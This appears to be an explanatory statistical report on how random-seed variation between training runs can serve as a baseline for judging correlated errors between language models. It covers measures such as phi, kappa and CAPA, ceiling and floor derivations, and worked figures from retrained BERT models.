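# Random-seed variation as a baseline for error correlation between AI models

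## What does a random seed change, and how is shared error measured?

Random-seed variation is the difference between machine-learning models trained by the same procedure with different random choices. Researchers mostly treat it as noise and average it away before comparing two methods. It can also serve as a baseline for judging whether two models fail together unusually often, since that requires some idea of how often models fail together when only their random choices differ.

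A baseline is useful because language models from different companies tend to miss the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that when two models are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer far more often than they would by guessing randomly. This makes one company's model less useful for checking another's. The usual explanation, which may well be right, is that developers train their models on much of the same public text.

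An error correlation between two models can't be interpreted without a baseline. Suppose two developers' models have an error correlation of 0.5, where 0 means independent failures and 1 means identical ones. If retraining one of those models from scratch on the same data, changing only the seed, produced a model that correlated with the original at 0.95, then 0.5 would be low, and the interesting question would be why the two developers' models differ so much. If the retrained model correlated with the original at only 0.55, the developers' models would fail together nearly as often as two runs of the same training procedure. The correlation between the original and retrained models is the *seed baseline*, which is the error correlation, or the disagreement, between two models that share everything but the seed.

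### Recipe and seed

A *recipe* is everything about a training procedure except chance: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network), the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment to the network) and the number of training steps. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) made the same distinction between a model "artifact" and the "procedure" that produces it. They worried that most published results about BERT, an early language model from Google, rested on a few released copies, so nobody could tell whether a result was due to BERT's design or peculiar to one copy. They trained 25 new copies on one recipe, changing only the initial weights and the order of the data, and released them all.

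The *random seed* is the number that fixes a training run's random choices. A formula generates a long sequence of numbers from the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The program uses this sequence to set the network's initial weights and shuffle the training data, so runs with different seeds start from different weights and process the same examples in a different order. Some training methods also use dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists these same three sources of randomness for fine-tuning, the later, task-specific training of BERT.

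Changing only a model's initial weights or only its data order seems to produce most of the variation in results that changing both does. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, trained BERT on three small datasets with every combination of 25 weight initialisations and 25 data orders, 625 runs per dataset. On one, a paraphrase-detection dataset, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.061 over all runs, 0.058 with the initialisation fixed and 0.059 with the data order fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reported a similar pattern for a 300-million-parameter language model trained from scratch. The final loss (the model's average prediction error) had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did and 0.0072 when only the order did, though these figures are rough because each comes from five runs.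 In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), even models with 1.3 billion parameters varied substantially in benchmark accuracy when the data order stayed fixed and only the initial weights changed.

What a random seed changes depends on the training code, which makes studies harder to compare. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) retrained the Pythia models, an open family of small language models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Its software shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes both the sequences and their order. In the training code for *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a paper on models that read images and text, the seed set the initial weights and dropout but not the shuffle, so all three runs used the data in the same order.

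The PolyPythias collection includes variants of the 160-million-parameter model that are supposed to differ from the original only in initial weights or only in data order. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compared such variants and suggested that data order may make somewhat more difference than initialisation. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) then checked the earliest saved states and found that the "weight-seed" variants had the same initial weights and data order as the original. If both papers used the same files, the first did not measure the effect of initialisation. The weight-seed variants should also have stayed identical to the original, but by the end of training their weights were about as far from the original's as those of the variants with a different data order. Some perturbation in the run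 was evidently enough to produce a different model, even with the same initial weights and data order.

### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Language models usually go through at least two stages of training, a long general one (pretraining) and a shorter task-specific one (fine-tuning). Each stage has its own seed, and a researcher can change either alone. A pretraining seed sets the starting values of all the model's parameters. Dodge and colleagues started every run from the same pretrained BERT, so their fine-tuning seeds set the order of the task data and the starting values of just one small final layer, about 0.0006% of the model's parameters.

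Changing the seed moved the scores a good deal. On a textual-entailment set, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, the best run scored 77.3%, while an earlier paper had reported 70.4% for the same model. Some of the spread came from runs that failed and scored about as well as always giving the most common answer, so a seed baseline that includes such runs partly measures how often training fails.

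The pretraining seed matters more than the fine-tuning seed for comparisons between developers, because separate developers normally pretrain separately. It may also be the larger source of variation. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small networks on statements about the positions of cities, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each network on a new geometric task using cities from within one region at a time, and tested it on questions that mixed regions. The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Fine-tuning seven of the networks with fourteen different seeds each changed the results far less, except in networks on the border between generalising and not generalising. These six-layer networks, trained only on city coordinates,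 are very different from commercial chatbots, so the ratio between the two effects should not be applied to chatbots. But the result suggests that a baseline built from fine-tuning seeds alone can make a training recipe look more repeatable than it is.

After training, a language model can still draw its answer at random from the options to which it assigns high probability, so it may answer the same question differently on two occasions. This variation within one model is separate from the seed baseline, which concerns variation between two models.

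### Two models and one hundred questions

Take a test of 100 questions, each with two possible answers, and two models, A and B. Each misses 20 questions, and they miss 12 of the same ones. (The example is invented. The arithmetic on it, here and below, is this report's own, and so are the derivations that name no source.)

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
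| A wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The simplest measure is *disagreement*, the share of questions on which the two models give different answers. With only two options, they differ exactly when one is right and the other wrong, so disagreement is (8 + 8)/100, or 16%.

Someone who plans to use B to check A will care more about the conditional probability that B errs when A does. That is 12/20, or 0.60, three times B's overall error rate of 0.20. If the models failed independently, they would share only 4 errors (20% of A's 20) instead of 12.

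The correlation coefficient turns this excess into a number on a fixed scale. Score every miss as 1 and every correct answer as 0, then take the ordinary correlation between the two columns; for columns of zeros and ones, statisticians call it *phi*. Write $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the two error rates and $q_{12}$ for the share of questions that both models miss:

$$\phi = \frac{q_{12} - q_1 q_2}{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}}$$

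Here that comes to (0.12 − 0.04)/0.16, or 0.50.

Why not just report agreement? A and B agree on 84% of the questions, which sounds like a lot. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, were comparing image-recognition networks with human observers, and they pointed out that two observers who are usually right will agree on most questions whether or not they have anything in common. Their remedy, *error consistency*, is Cohen's kappa (a standard correction for chance agreement) applied to the right-or-wrong records. With accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$, the agreement to expect from independent models is

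$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)$$

and with $c_{\text{obs}}$ for the share of questions that both get right or both get wrong,

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

In the example, chance alone yields 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.50. Now keep the agreement at 84% and change only how accurate the two models are:

| Accuracy of each model | Agreement expected by chance | Observed agreement | Error consistency |
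|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 84% | 0.68 |
| 80% | 68% | 84% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 0.11 |

The same 84% is strong evidence of shared failure in the top row but almost no evidence of it in the bottom row. Many retraining studies report only the disagreement rate $d$, which can be converted to $\phi = 1 - d/(2q(1-q))$ if the questions have two options and both models have the same error rate $q$.

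Phi and kappa both came out at 0.50 because they are equal whenever the two error rates are equal. The kappa fraction is then $2(q_{12} - q^2)$ over $2q(1-q)$, and cancelling the twos gives phi. When the error rates differ, the two measures still have the same numerator after the factor of two is cancelled, but kappa divides it by the ordinary average of $q_1(1-q_2)$ and $q_2(1-q_1)$, while phi divides it by their geometric mean. The ordinary average is never smaller than the geometric mean, so kappa is never further from zero than phi. Geirhos and colleagues left out correlation coefficients because earlier statistical work had found correlation unsuitable as a measure of agreement. The choice hardly matters for two seeds of one recipe, whose accuracies are usually close, but it can matter for models from two developers. As Geirhos and colleagues put it, kappa corrects for accuracy "but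 is not independent from it". Suppose one model misses 10 of 100 questions and another misses those 10 and 20 more. Phi is then only 0.51 and kappa 0.41, the highest values possible with those accuracies.

Van der Wal and colleagues also use Cohen's kappa, but they compute it on the *answers* their models choose, not on whether those answers are right, so a value of 0.5 in their work is not an error consistency of 0.5.

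### When there are several wrong answers

Two models that both miss a two-option question must have given the same answer, but on a four-option question they may have chosen different wrong answers. Phi and error consistency don't distinguish between matching and different wrong answers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case, in which two models that are always wrong but never give the same answer have a perfect error consistency of 1.

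Suppose each of the 100 questions has four options, the table of right and wrong answers is unchanged, and A and B choose the same wrong option on 9 of the 12 questions they both miss. Phi is still 0.50, but disagreement rises to 19% because the models also choose different answers on the other 3.

Kim and colleagues look at the shared misses alone. Their measure, *agreement when both wrong*, is

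$$\frac{\text{questions on which both models give the same wrong answer}}{\text{questions that both models miss}}$$

which here is 9/12, or 0.75. If wrong answers were uniform random picks among $k-1$ wrong options, the expected value would be $1/(k-1)$, so 1/3 for four options. (On a test with varying numbers of options one averages $1/(k-1)$ over the questions; for one leaderboard, where most questions had ten, the average was 0.127.) Correct answers never enter the calculation, so they can't inflate it. The cost is that the measure is blind to how *often* the models fail together. Two models that share a single miss out of a hundred, and choose the same wrong option on it, score a perfect 1.

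Goel and colleagues instead keep the form of error consistency and change both ingredients. Their Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, works on the probability that each model assigns to each option. For a test $D$ whose questions $x$ have options $O(x)$, the observed agreement is

$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$$

the chance that the two would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For the expected agreement, write $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ for the average probability that each model puts on the correct option, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones:

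$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1}$$

CAPA is then $(c^{p}_{\text{obs}} - c^{p}_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c^{p}_{\text{exp}})$. If the probabilities are unavailable, one assigns 1 to the chosen option and 0 to the others. With two options per question, this 0/1 version reduces to error consistency. On the four-option example, it gives 0.45. It would give 0.54 if A and B had chosen the same wrong option on all 12 questions they both missed, and 0.19 if they had done so on none of them. Phi is 0.50 in all three cases.

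CAPA uses probabilities because a model's choice alone doesn't show its confidence. If one model puts 0.51 on the first option and another puts 0.49 on it, the two are nearly the same, but comparing only their choices would count as a full disagreement. Goel and colleagues prove that using probabilities also keeps CAPA below 1, and it can be far below. For example, suppose a model answers two-option questions, always puts 0.8 on its choice and is right 80% of the time. Its CAPA with an exact copy of itself is about 0.26. A CAPA of 0.26 between models from different developers might therefore mean that they are only weakly similar or that they don't differ at all. Computing a seed baseline with the same formula is one way to find out which.

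Both CAPA and the $1/(k-1)$ baseline assume that one wrong option is as tempting as another. Real test questions don't work like that; their writers often include an option meant to catch people out. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate the temptation question by question, from how often *other* models agree when they are wrong. They count the cases in which both models give the same wrong answer as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong, which in the four-option example is 9/28, or 0.32. For independent models with wrong-answer rates $p_i$ and $p_j$, they expect

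$$\frac{p_i p_j}{p_i + p_j - p_i p_j}\,\bar h$$

where $\bar h$ is the average rate at which the other models, when wrong, choose the same option. They correct for chance in the same way as before. With $\bar h$ at the uniform value of 1/3, the corrected score for A and B is 0.30. Suppose instead that the other models agree on 75% of their shared misses. The score drops only to 0.26, but its meaning changes, because 75% is also the rate for A and B. Their matching wrong answers are then no more than any pair of models would produce on those questions, and what is left of the correlation comes from missing the same questions in the first place.

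## Why does disagreement between seeds set a floor for disagreement between developers?

Two runs of one recipe tend to miss the same questions, because some questions are harder for that recipe than others. If 90% of runs miss a question, both runs in a pair will usually miss it, but if only 1% miss it, both almost never will. That percentage is the question's *item failure probability*, the chance, over seeds, that a model trained on a given recipe gets it wrong. Each question has one such probability for recipe A and another for recipe B, and these probabilities limit how closely models from the two recipes can match. The two seed baselines therefore set a floor for how much the models disagree on average and, for the same reason, a ceiling on their error correlation.

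The model comes from software engineering. Builders of aircraft and railway signals sometimes commission several versions of a program from separate teams, hoping that the versions won't all fail on the same input. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treated each version as a random draw from all the programs that teams might write to one specification. They gave each input $x$ a probability $\theta(x)$ that such a program fails on it. They admitted that real software studies would seldom draw programs as a strict random sample. Training runs fit the assumption better, since each new seed gives a random draw from the models the recipe can produce.

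### How independent runs come to fail together

Take a single question $x$. Two runs of A with independent seeds have no influence on each other, so the chance that both miss it is $\theta_A(x)^2$. Now average over the whole test, writing $E$ for that average and $q_A = E[\theta_A]$ for the recipe's overall error rate. Both runs miss an expected share $E[\theta_A^2]$ of the questions, whereas multiplying the two error rates gives only $q_A^2$. The gap is the error covariance, and by the definition of variance

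$$E[\theta_A^2] - q_A^2 = \operatorname{Var}(\theta_A)$$

The error covariance of two seeds of A is the variance of A's item failure probabilities. Eckhardt and Lee proved that independently drawn programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard. The argument holds even if errors within a run are correlated, so that the run misses whole families of questions together, as long as the two runs are independent of each other.

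Programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a contrived example with five possible inputs and four possible programs. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so two independent failures should coincide about once in 30,000 uses. Two randomly chosen programs actually fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because almost every use involves an input that no program fails on and the failures are concentrated on a few rare inputs.

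Neural networks behave in the same way. Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023), in *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, trained 20 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories. For every pair of networks, the number of identical mistakes was at least 35% of the pair's average number of errors. Independent errors spread evenly over the nine wrong categories would have given under 2%, at the networks' average accuracy of 84.5%. Each network was also trained on its own random subset of the training images, so the runs differed in slightly more than the seed.

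Dividing the covariance by $q_A(1-q_A)$ gives the seed baseline as a phi:

$$\phi(A,A) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\theta_A)}{q_A(1-q_A)}$$

The expected error correlation between seeds is 1 if every seed misses exactly the same questions and 0 if all questions are equally hard. It can't be negative because it is proportional to the variance in difficulty across questions.

### From one recipe to two

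Littlewood and Miller extended the model to two development methods in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). The same steps work for two recipes. On question $x$, a run of A and an independent run of B both fail with probability $\theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x)$, so their error covariance is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] - q_A q_B = \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

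This covariance can be negative if the questions that are hard for A are easy for B. Littlewood and Miller calculated it for programs from two earlier experiments and found it positive in one and negative in the other, though Littlewood and colleagues call the negative case rather contrived.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that a covariance is never larger than the square root of the product of the two variances. Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{q_A(1-q_A)\,q_B(1-q_B)}$ turns everything into phis:

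$$\phi(A,B) \le \sqrt{\phi(A,A)\,\phi(B,B)}$$

This is the ceiling. The gap below it also has an exact meaning. If $r(\theta_A,\theta_B)$ is the correlation between the two recipes' item failure probabilities, then

$$\phi(A,B) = r(\theta_A,\theta_B)\,\sqrt{\phi(A,A)\,\phi(B,B)}$$

The two factors measure how similar the recipes are and how repeatable each one is. The ceiling also holds for error consistency, measured by kappa, because kappa equals phi when the average error rates are equal and is never further from zero than phi when they differ.

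These phis use error rates averaged over seeds, while in practice one computes phi separately for each pair of models and then averages. The ceiling survives that change. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, a paper on whether different networks represent the world alike, show that the bound covers any average score that is an inner product of one quantity from each model. Phi is such a score. Take each model's column of zeros and ones, subtract its mean and scale the column to length 1, and the inner product of two columns is their phi. (A model with no errors, or nothing but errors, has no phi and has to be left out.)

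### The floor on disagreement

Disagreement obeys a similar limit, and the algebra is easier. On a two-option question, a run of A and a run of B give different answers with probability $\theta_A(1-\theta_B) + \theta_B(1-\theta_A)$. For two runs of A, the probability is $2\theta_A(1-\theta_A)$. Write $d$ for the expected disagreement over the test. Expanding the brackets and averaging gives

$$d(A,B) = \frac{d(A,A) + d(B,B)}{2} + E\big[(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2\big]$$

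The last term is an average of squares, so it can't be negative. The disagreement between A and B is therefore at least the average of the two seed-to-seed disagreements. With more than two options, half the squared distance between the recipes' answer probabilities replaces $(\theta_A-\theta_B)^2$, and the same floor holds.

Suppose two seeds of A disagree on 12% of questions and two seeds of B disagree on 16%. The floor for disagreement between A and B is the average, 14%. If the developers' models disagree on 20%, only 6 points come from differences between the recipes, such as their data or designs. The other 14 would remain if the recipes had identical answer probabilities and the same average seed disagreement.

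### What does a correlation of 0.45 mean?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seed baselines, measured as error correlations, are 0.60 for recipe A and 0.50 for recipe B, and that a model from each recipe has an error correlation of 0.45 with the other. The ceiling is $\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.50}$, or 0.55, and 0.45 is 82% of it. Nearly the same questions are therefore hard for models from both recipes, and most of the difference between the two models' errors is due to chance.

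The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out this ratio for human test scores in *The Proof and Measurement of Association between two things* (1904). Unreliable measurements make two traits look less correlated than they are, so he divided the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two measurements' reliabilities. Spearman (1910) defended the formula, writing that a correlation between two traits has little scientific value if it depends on "the mere efficiency with which they happen to have been measured".

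Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, apply the correction to numbers that vary with the training seed. They define reliability as the share of the variance between items that comes from differences in the items' averages over seeds, and they treat the rest as noise. When each item is scored right or wrong, that average is the item's failure probability, and the reliability of a single run is $\operatorname{Var}(\theta_A)/(q_A(1-q_A))$, which is the seed baseline. The corrected ratio therefore estimates $r(\theta_A,\theta_B)$, the correlation between the two recipes' failure probabilities after seed noise is averaged out.

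Training more models per developer narrows the gap between 0.45 and 0.82. If each developer trained ten models and counted how many missed each question, the expected correlation between the two sets of counts would be about 0.76. A longer test wouldn't close the gap. *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics*, an old textbook, warns that with errors of observation, too, merely adding observations doesn't remove the shortfall.

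For someone who wants one released model to catch another's mistakes, the relevant figure is 0.45, the error correlation between single models from the two recipes, chance included. The corrected figure of 0.82 is for someone who wants to know whether the recipes themselves differ. In *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, Schumacker relays a similar caution from psychological testing that the correction can show whether measurement error is making a correlation low, but doesn't improve the measures or their predictive power.

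### With only one baseline

Often only one of the two recipes has a second run. If B's baseline is unknown, $\phi(B,B)$ could be as high as 1, so the ceiling becomes $\sqrt{\phi(A,A)}$. If A's baseline is 0.50, the ceiling is 0.71. A cross-developer correlation of 0.60 would then be below the ceiling, even though it is higher than A's correlation with its own retrained copy.

Two seeds of a model A can agree less with each other than with a competitor's model B. Suppose half the questions on a test are hard and half are easy. Each seed of A misses a hard question with probability 0.85 and an easy one with probability 0.15, while every seed of B misses all the hard questions and none of the easy ones. Two seeds of A have a phi of 0.49, but a seed of A and a seed of B have a phi of 0.70, because B consistently misses the questions that A only tends to miss. Two seeds of A disagree on 25.5%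 of questions, while A and B disagree on only 15%.

With only A's baseline, the floor on disagreement drops to half of $d(A,A)$, here about 12.8%. Being "more alike than two seeds of A" is the same as being "above the ceiling" only if B's baseline is no higher than A's. Littlewood and colleagues describe a related problem in software, where pairing method A with a different but much less reliable method B can produce more joint failures than using A twice. They compare raw joint failure rates, which rise with B's error rate regardless of the correlation.

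### Below, at and above the ceiling

A value well below the ceiling means that the recipes tend to fail on different questions. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) reports a pronounced case, using 18 further-trained versions of two small language models for mathematics. It measured how much each version improved on problems that its original model seldom solved. Versions of the same original tended to improve on the same problems. On 152 problems common to both originals, the best predictor could be expected to reach a correlation of 0.90 with the versions' average improvement for one original and 0.91 for the other. But the average improvements for the two originals had a correlation of only 0.25 with each other.

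Each of those limits is the square root of a reliability, so the ceiling for the comparison is their product, 0.82, and the corrected ratio is about 0.31 (this report's arithmetic). The versions came from different groups using different methods, and Duan measured improvements rather than errors, so this isn't a pure seed comparison. Still, the difference is real, because noise can't explain a correlation so far below that ceiling.

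A ratio below 1 can come from a difference in ability as well as from different weak spots. In the earlier example, one model misses 10 questions and the other misses the same 10 and 20 more. If every seed repeated these errors exactly, both baselines and the ceiling would be 1, but phi would still be 0.51, because two recipes with such different error rates can't have perfectly correlated failures.

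At the ceiling, the two sets of item failure probabilities rise and fall together in exact proportion. If the error rates and the baselines are also equal, the two sets are identical, and right-or-wrong records could not distinguish a run of B from another run of A. Such a match would not prove that the developers had used the same training data, because ambiguous questions and mistakes in the answer key could also produce it by raising failure rates for models from any recipe.

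No degree of similarity between recipes can produce a value clearly above the ceiling. The ceiling holds only if the runs are independent, every comparison uses the same items, and the values are averaged over seeds, so at least one of these conditions must have failed.

Two models are not independent if one inherits something from a particular run of the other. If a developer fine-tunes A's released weights and publishes the result as B, B inherits effects of A's seed that a second run of A would not repeat. A and B can then be far more alike than any two separate runs of A. Distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs, can have the same effect, so Duan left two distilled models and their teacher out of the set of independent runs. Shared weights and distillation are the first things to check when two released models have nearly identical errors.

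Shared training data is different, and the difference matters for explaining why developers' models fail together. The data belongs to the recipe. If A and B learned from the same web pages, their item failure probabilities will probably be more alike, which moves $\phi(A,B)$ up towards the ceiling. It can't push it through, as long as the runs are otherwise independent. (Web pages full of text that A's released model wrote would be an exception, since they carry traces of one particular run.)

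Measurements can also fail to be independent. Duan first subtracted the same estimate of the original model's performance from every version's score, so any error in that estimate affected every result and made the versions look more alike. Using separate estimates lowered the ceiling on agreement from about 0.9 to 0.80 and 0.84 on the main sets of problems. A ceiling that is too high makes two recipes look more different than they are.

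The items have to be the same because the baseline depends on the test as well as the recipe. Geirhos and colleagues require identical stimuli even for a single comparison, and here there are three. Adding a block of very easy questions changes the variance of the item failure probabilities, and therefore the baseline. The prompt counts as part of the item, so a ceiling measured with one prompt format is a poor guide to a correlation measured with another. Li and Ni tested two small language models on the same science questions and found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples, but trailed by 16.6 points when it contained two.

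Averaging over seeds matters because the ceiling doesn't apply to any single pair. Salako notes in a thesis on coincident software failures that the joint failure rate of two specific programs is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance of their actual failure records, which can be positive or negative. Only the average of this covariance over many pairs equals the variance or covariance of the item failure probabilities. A well-known 1980s experiment by Knight and Leveson, which used 27 versions of one program, shows how much specific combinations can differ. Littlewood and colleagues report that groups of three versions deciding by majority vote were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, but some groups were considerably worse than some single versions.

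On a short test, chance alone can push a pair's ratio above 1, so a ratio of 1.05 from a handful of runs is not evidence of copying. In the earlier example of two models that each miss 20 questions out of 100, phi is 0.50 if they share 12 misses and 0.625 if they share 14. The baselines are also estimates, and the ratio becomes unstable if one of them is close to zero. Li and Ni correlated two measures of how hard a training image is, separately within each of 100 image categories, using two seeds and about 500 images per category. Spearman's correction gave impossible correlations, with absolute values above 1, in 70 of the 100 categories, and the largest was 24,000. When they pooled all 50,000 images and took the correlation across different seeds, their more cautious version of the correction raised it from 0.64 to a plausible 0.88.

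Released models may not be random draws from a developer's training runs. If a developer trains a model several times and releases the best one, the right baseline would come from runs selected the same way.

### Agreement when both wrong has no ceiling

The ceiling does not apply to some sensible measures of similarity. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two models count as agreeing if their values lie within a set tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 1 point, runs of A score 70 or 72 with equal chance, and runs of B always score 71. Two runs of A agree half the time and two runs of B always agree, so the ceiling would be $\sqrt{0.5 \times 1}$, or 0.71, but A and B always agree because their scores always differ by exactly 1 point.

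Agreement when both wrong escapes it for another reason. Take three items with four options each:

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | always the same wrong answer | random choice among the three wrong answers | always right |
| Recipe B | the same wrong answer as A | always right | random choice among the three wrong answers |

Two seeds of A both miss items 1 and 2. They give the same wrong answer on item 1 every time and on item 2 a third of the time, so on average they agree on (1 + 1/3)/2, or 0.67, of their shared errors. Two seeds of B have the same agreement rate, with item 3 in place of item 2. A model from A and a model from B both miss only item 1, where they always give the same wrong answer, so their agreement rate is 1.

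| | Two seeds of one recipe | One model of each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Phi | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Disagreement | 22% | 67% |
| Agreement when both wrong | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The recipes are far apart by phi and by disagreement, and they miss the same items less often than chance would predict. Measured by agreement when both wrong, however, they are more alike than two seeds of either recipe. That measure counts only shared misses, and the set of shared misses changes with the pair. Comparing A with B drops the items on which only one recipe struggles, which here are the items on which seeds of the same recipe give different answers.

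Dividing by all items, instead of only those both models get wrong, would restore the ceiling. The share of all items on which both models give the same wrong answer is 0.44 for two seeds of one recipe and 0.33 for A and B. Goel and colleagues' CAPA also keeps a ceiling, equal to the average of the two baselines, when the two recipes are equally accurate, because the correction for chance is then the same for every pair and CAPA rises with agreement. For agreement when both models are wrong, a seed baseline is still a useful reference point, but two developers' models can exceed it without any shared weights or distillation.

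## How often do language models retrained with a new seed make the same errors?

Two copies of BERT trained with the same recipe but different seeds have an error correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 on most of the tests that allow the calculation, and about 0.4 on one difficult test. The 2021 retraining experiments were published without these correlations, so this report calculated them from how often two copies gave the same answer or how much the result on each question varied between copies. The evidence on newer models is less direct.

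### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Sellam and colleagues pretrained each of their 25 copies of BERT for two million steps on English Wikipedia and a collection of books. Pretraining only teaches BERT to fill in missing words, so they fine-tuned every copy five times on each task in GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. Two fine-tuned models can share a pretrained copy and differ only in the fine-tuning seed, or come from different copies and differ in the pretraining seed as well. The table gives the average share of test examples on which two such models gave the same answer.

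| Task | Possible answers | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 2 | 91.5% | 89.7% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?) | 3 | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 2 | 91.7% | 90.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 2 | 95.0% | 93.2% |
| QQP (are two questions duplicates?) | 2 | 95.0% | 94.1% |
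| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2 | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 2 | 97.1% | 95.6% |

On six of the seven tasks, models with different pretraining seeds agree on about 90% or more of the examples. The exception is RTE, the textual-entailment dataset on which Dodge and colleagues got very different scores from different fine-tuning runs.

A new pretraining seed increases disagreement between models modestly. On MRPC, two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained copy disagree on 8.3% of the examples, compared with 9.6% for models fine-tuned from copies pretrained with different seeds. MNLI has the largest increase in the table, from 6.4% to 9.9%, though the increase can be larger on test data unlike the training data.

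### From agreement to error correlation

Converting these percentages into error correlations requires the models' error rate as well. Let $A$ be the agreement between two models, $e$ their error rate and $q_{12}$ the share of examples that both miss. On a task with two possible answers, each model is wrong alone on $e - q_{12}$ of the examples, and these are the examples on which the two disagree, so

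$$1 - A = 2(e - q_{12}), \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad q_{12} = \frac{A - 1 + 2e}{2}$$

Since disagreement is $1 - A$, the conversion to phi given earlier becomes

$$\phi = 1 - \frac{1-A}{2e(1-e)}$$

If the two error rates differ, their sum replaces $2e$ in the formula for $q_{12}$, which stays exact.

Sellam and colleagues give average accuracies for two of the two-answer tasks, 86.0% on MRPC and 65.5% on RTE.

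| | MRPC | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 14.0% | 34.5% |
| Both miss, if failures were independent | 2.0% | 11.9% |
| Both miss, different pretraining seeds | 9.2% | 21.0% |
| Phi, different pretraining seeds | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Phi, same pretraining seed | 0.66 | 0.43 |

When one model misses an example, a model with a different pretraining seed misses it 66% of the time on MRPC and 61% of the time on RTE. The error correlation is much lower on RTE, though, because models that get a third of RTE wrong would share many errors by chance. Fine-tuning runs that failed to learn the task may also have lowered the RTE correlation.

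The calculation combines figures that may describe different sets of runs. The accuracies are averages over only the five pretraining seeds for which Sellam and colleagues had also saved a half-trained version, all with the same learning rate. The agreement table doesn't list the runs or learning rates it covers. If the runs in that table had an accuracy two points lower or higher, phi on MRPC would be 0.64 or 0.55 instead of 0.60. On RTE it would stay between 0.38 and 0.42.

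Uncertainty about accuracy matters more when the models are more accurate. On SST-2, models with different pretraining seeds agree on 95.6% of the examples. The correlation between their errors (phi) is then 0.54 if they are right 95% of the time, and 0.68 if they are right 92.5% of the time.

MNLI has three possible answers, and there the conversion gives only bounds. Two models can both be wrong and still disagree. With $s$ for the share of examples on which both give the same wrong answer,

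$$A = 1 - 2e + q_{12} + s$$

and agreement alone can't separate $q_{12}$ from $s$. The accuracy on MNLI is 84.4%, so $e$ is 0.156, and $q_{12} + s$ comes to 0.213 for models with different pretraining seeds. Suppose they always chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Then $s$ would equal $q_{12}$, they would both miss 10.7% of the examples, and phi would be 0.62. At the other extreme, the two models could miss exactly the same 15.6% of the examples but choose different wrong answers on nearly two-thirds of them, and phi would be 1. I.e., the agreement figure fixes a minimum for the error correlation and no useful maximum.

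### Fifty models at each of five sizes

Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, published enough detail to calculate phi on MNLI directly. They wanted to know whether larger models do better on every example or only on average. Because seed noise could obscure the answer, they pretrained BERT with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from the 4-layer MINI to the 24-layer LARGE. They fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave them 50 models per size for each task. To save computing time, they pretrained on shorter passages than the original BERT's, which left their two largest models two to three points less accurate on MNLI than the originals.

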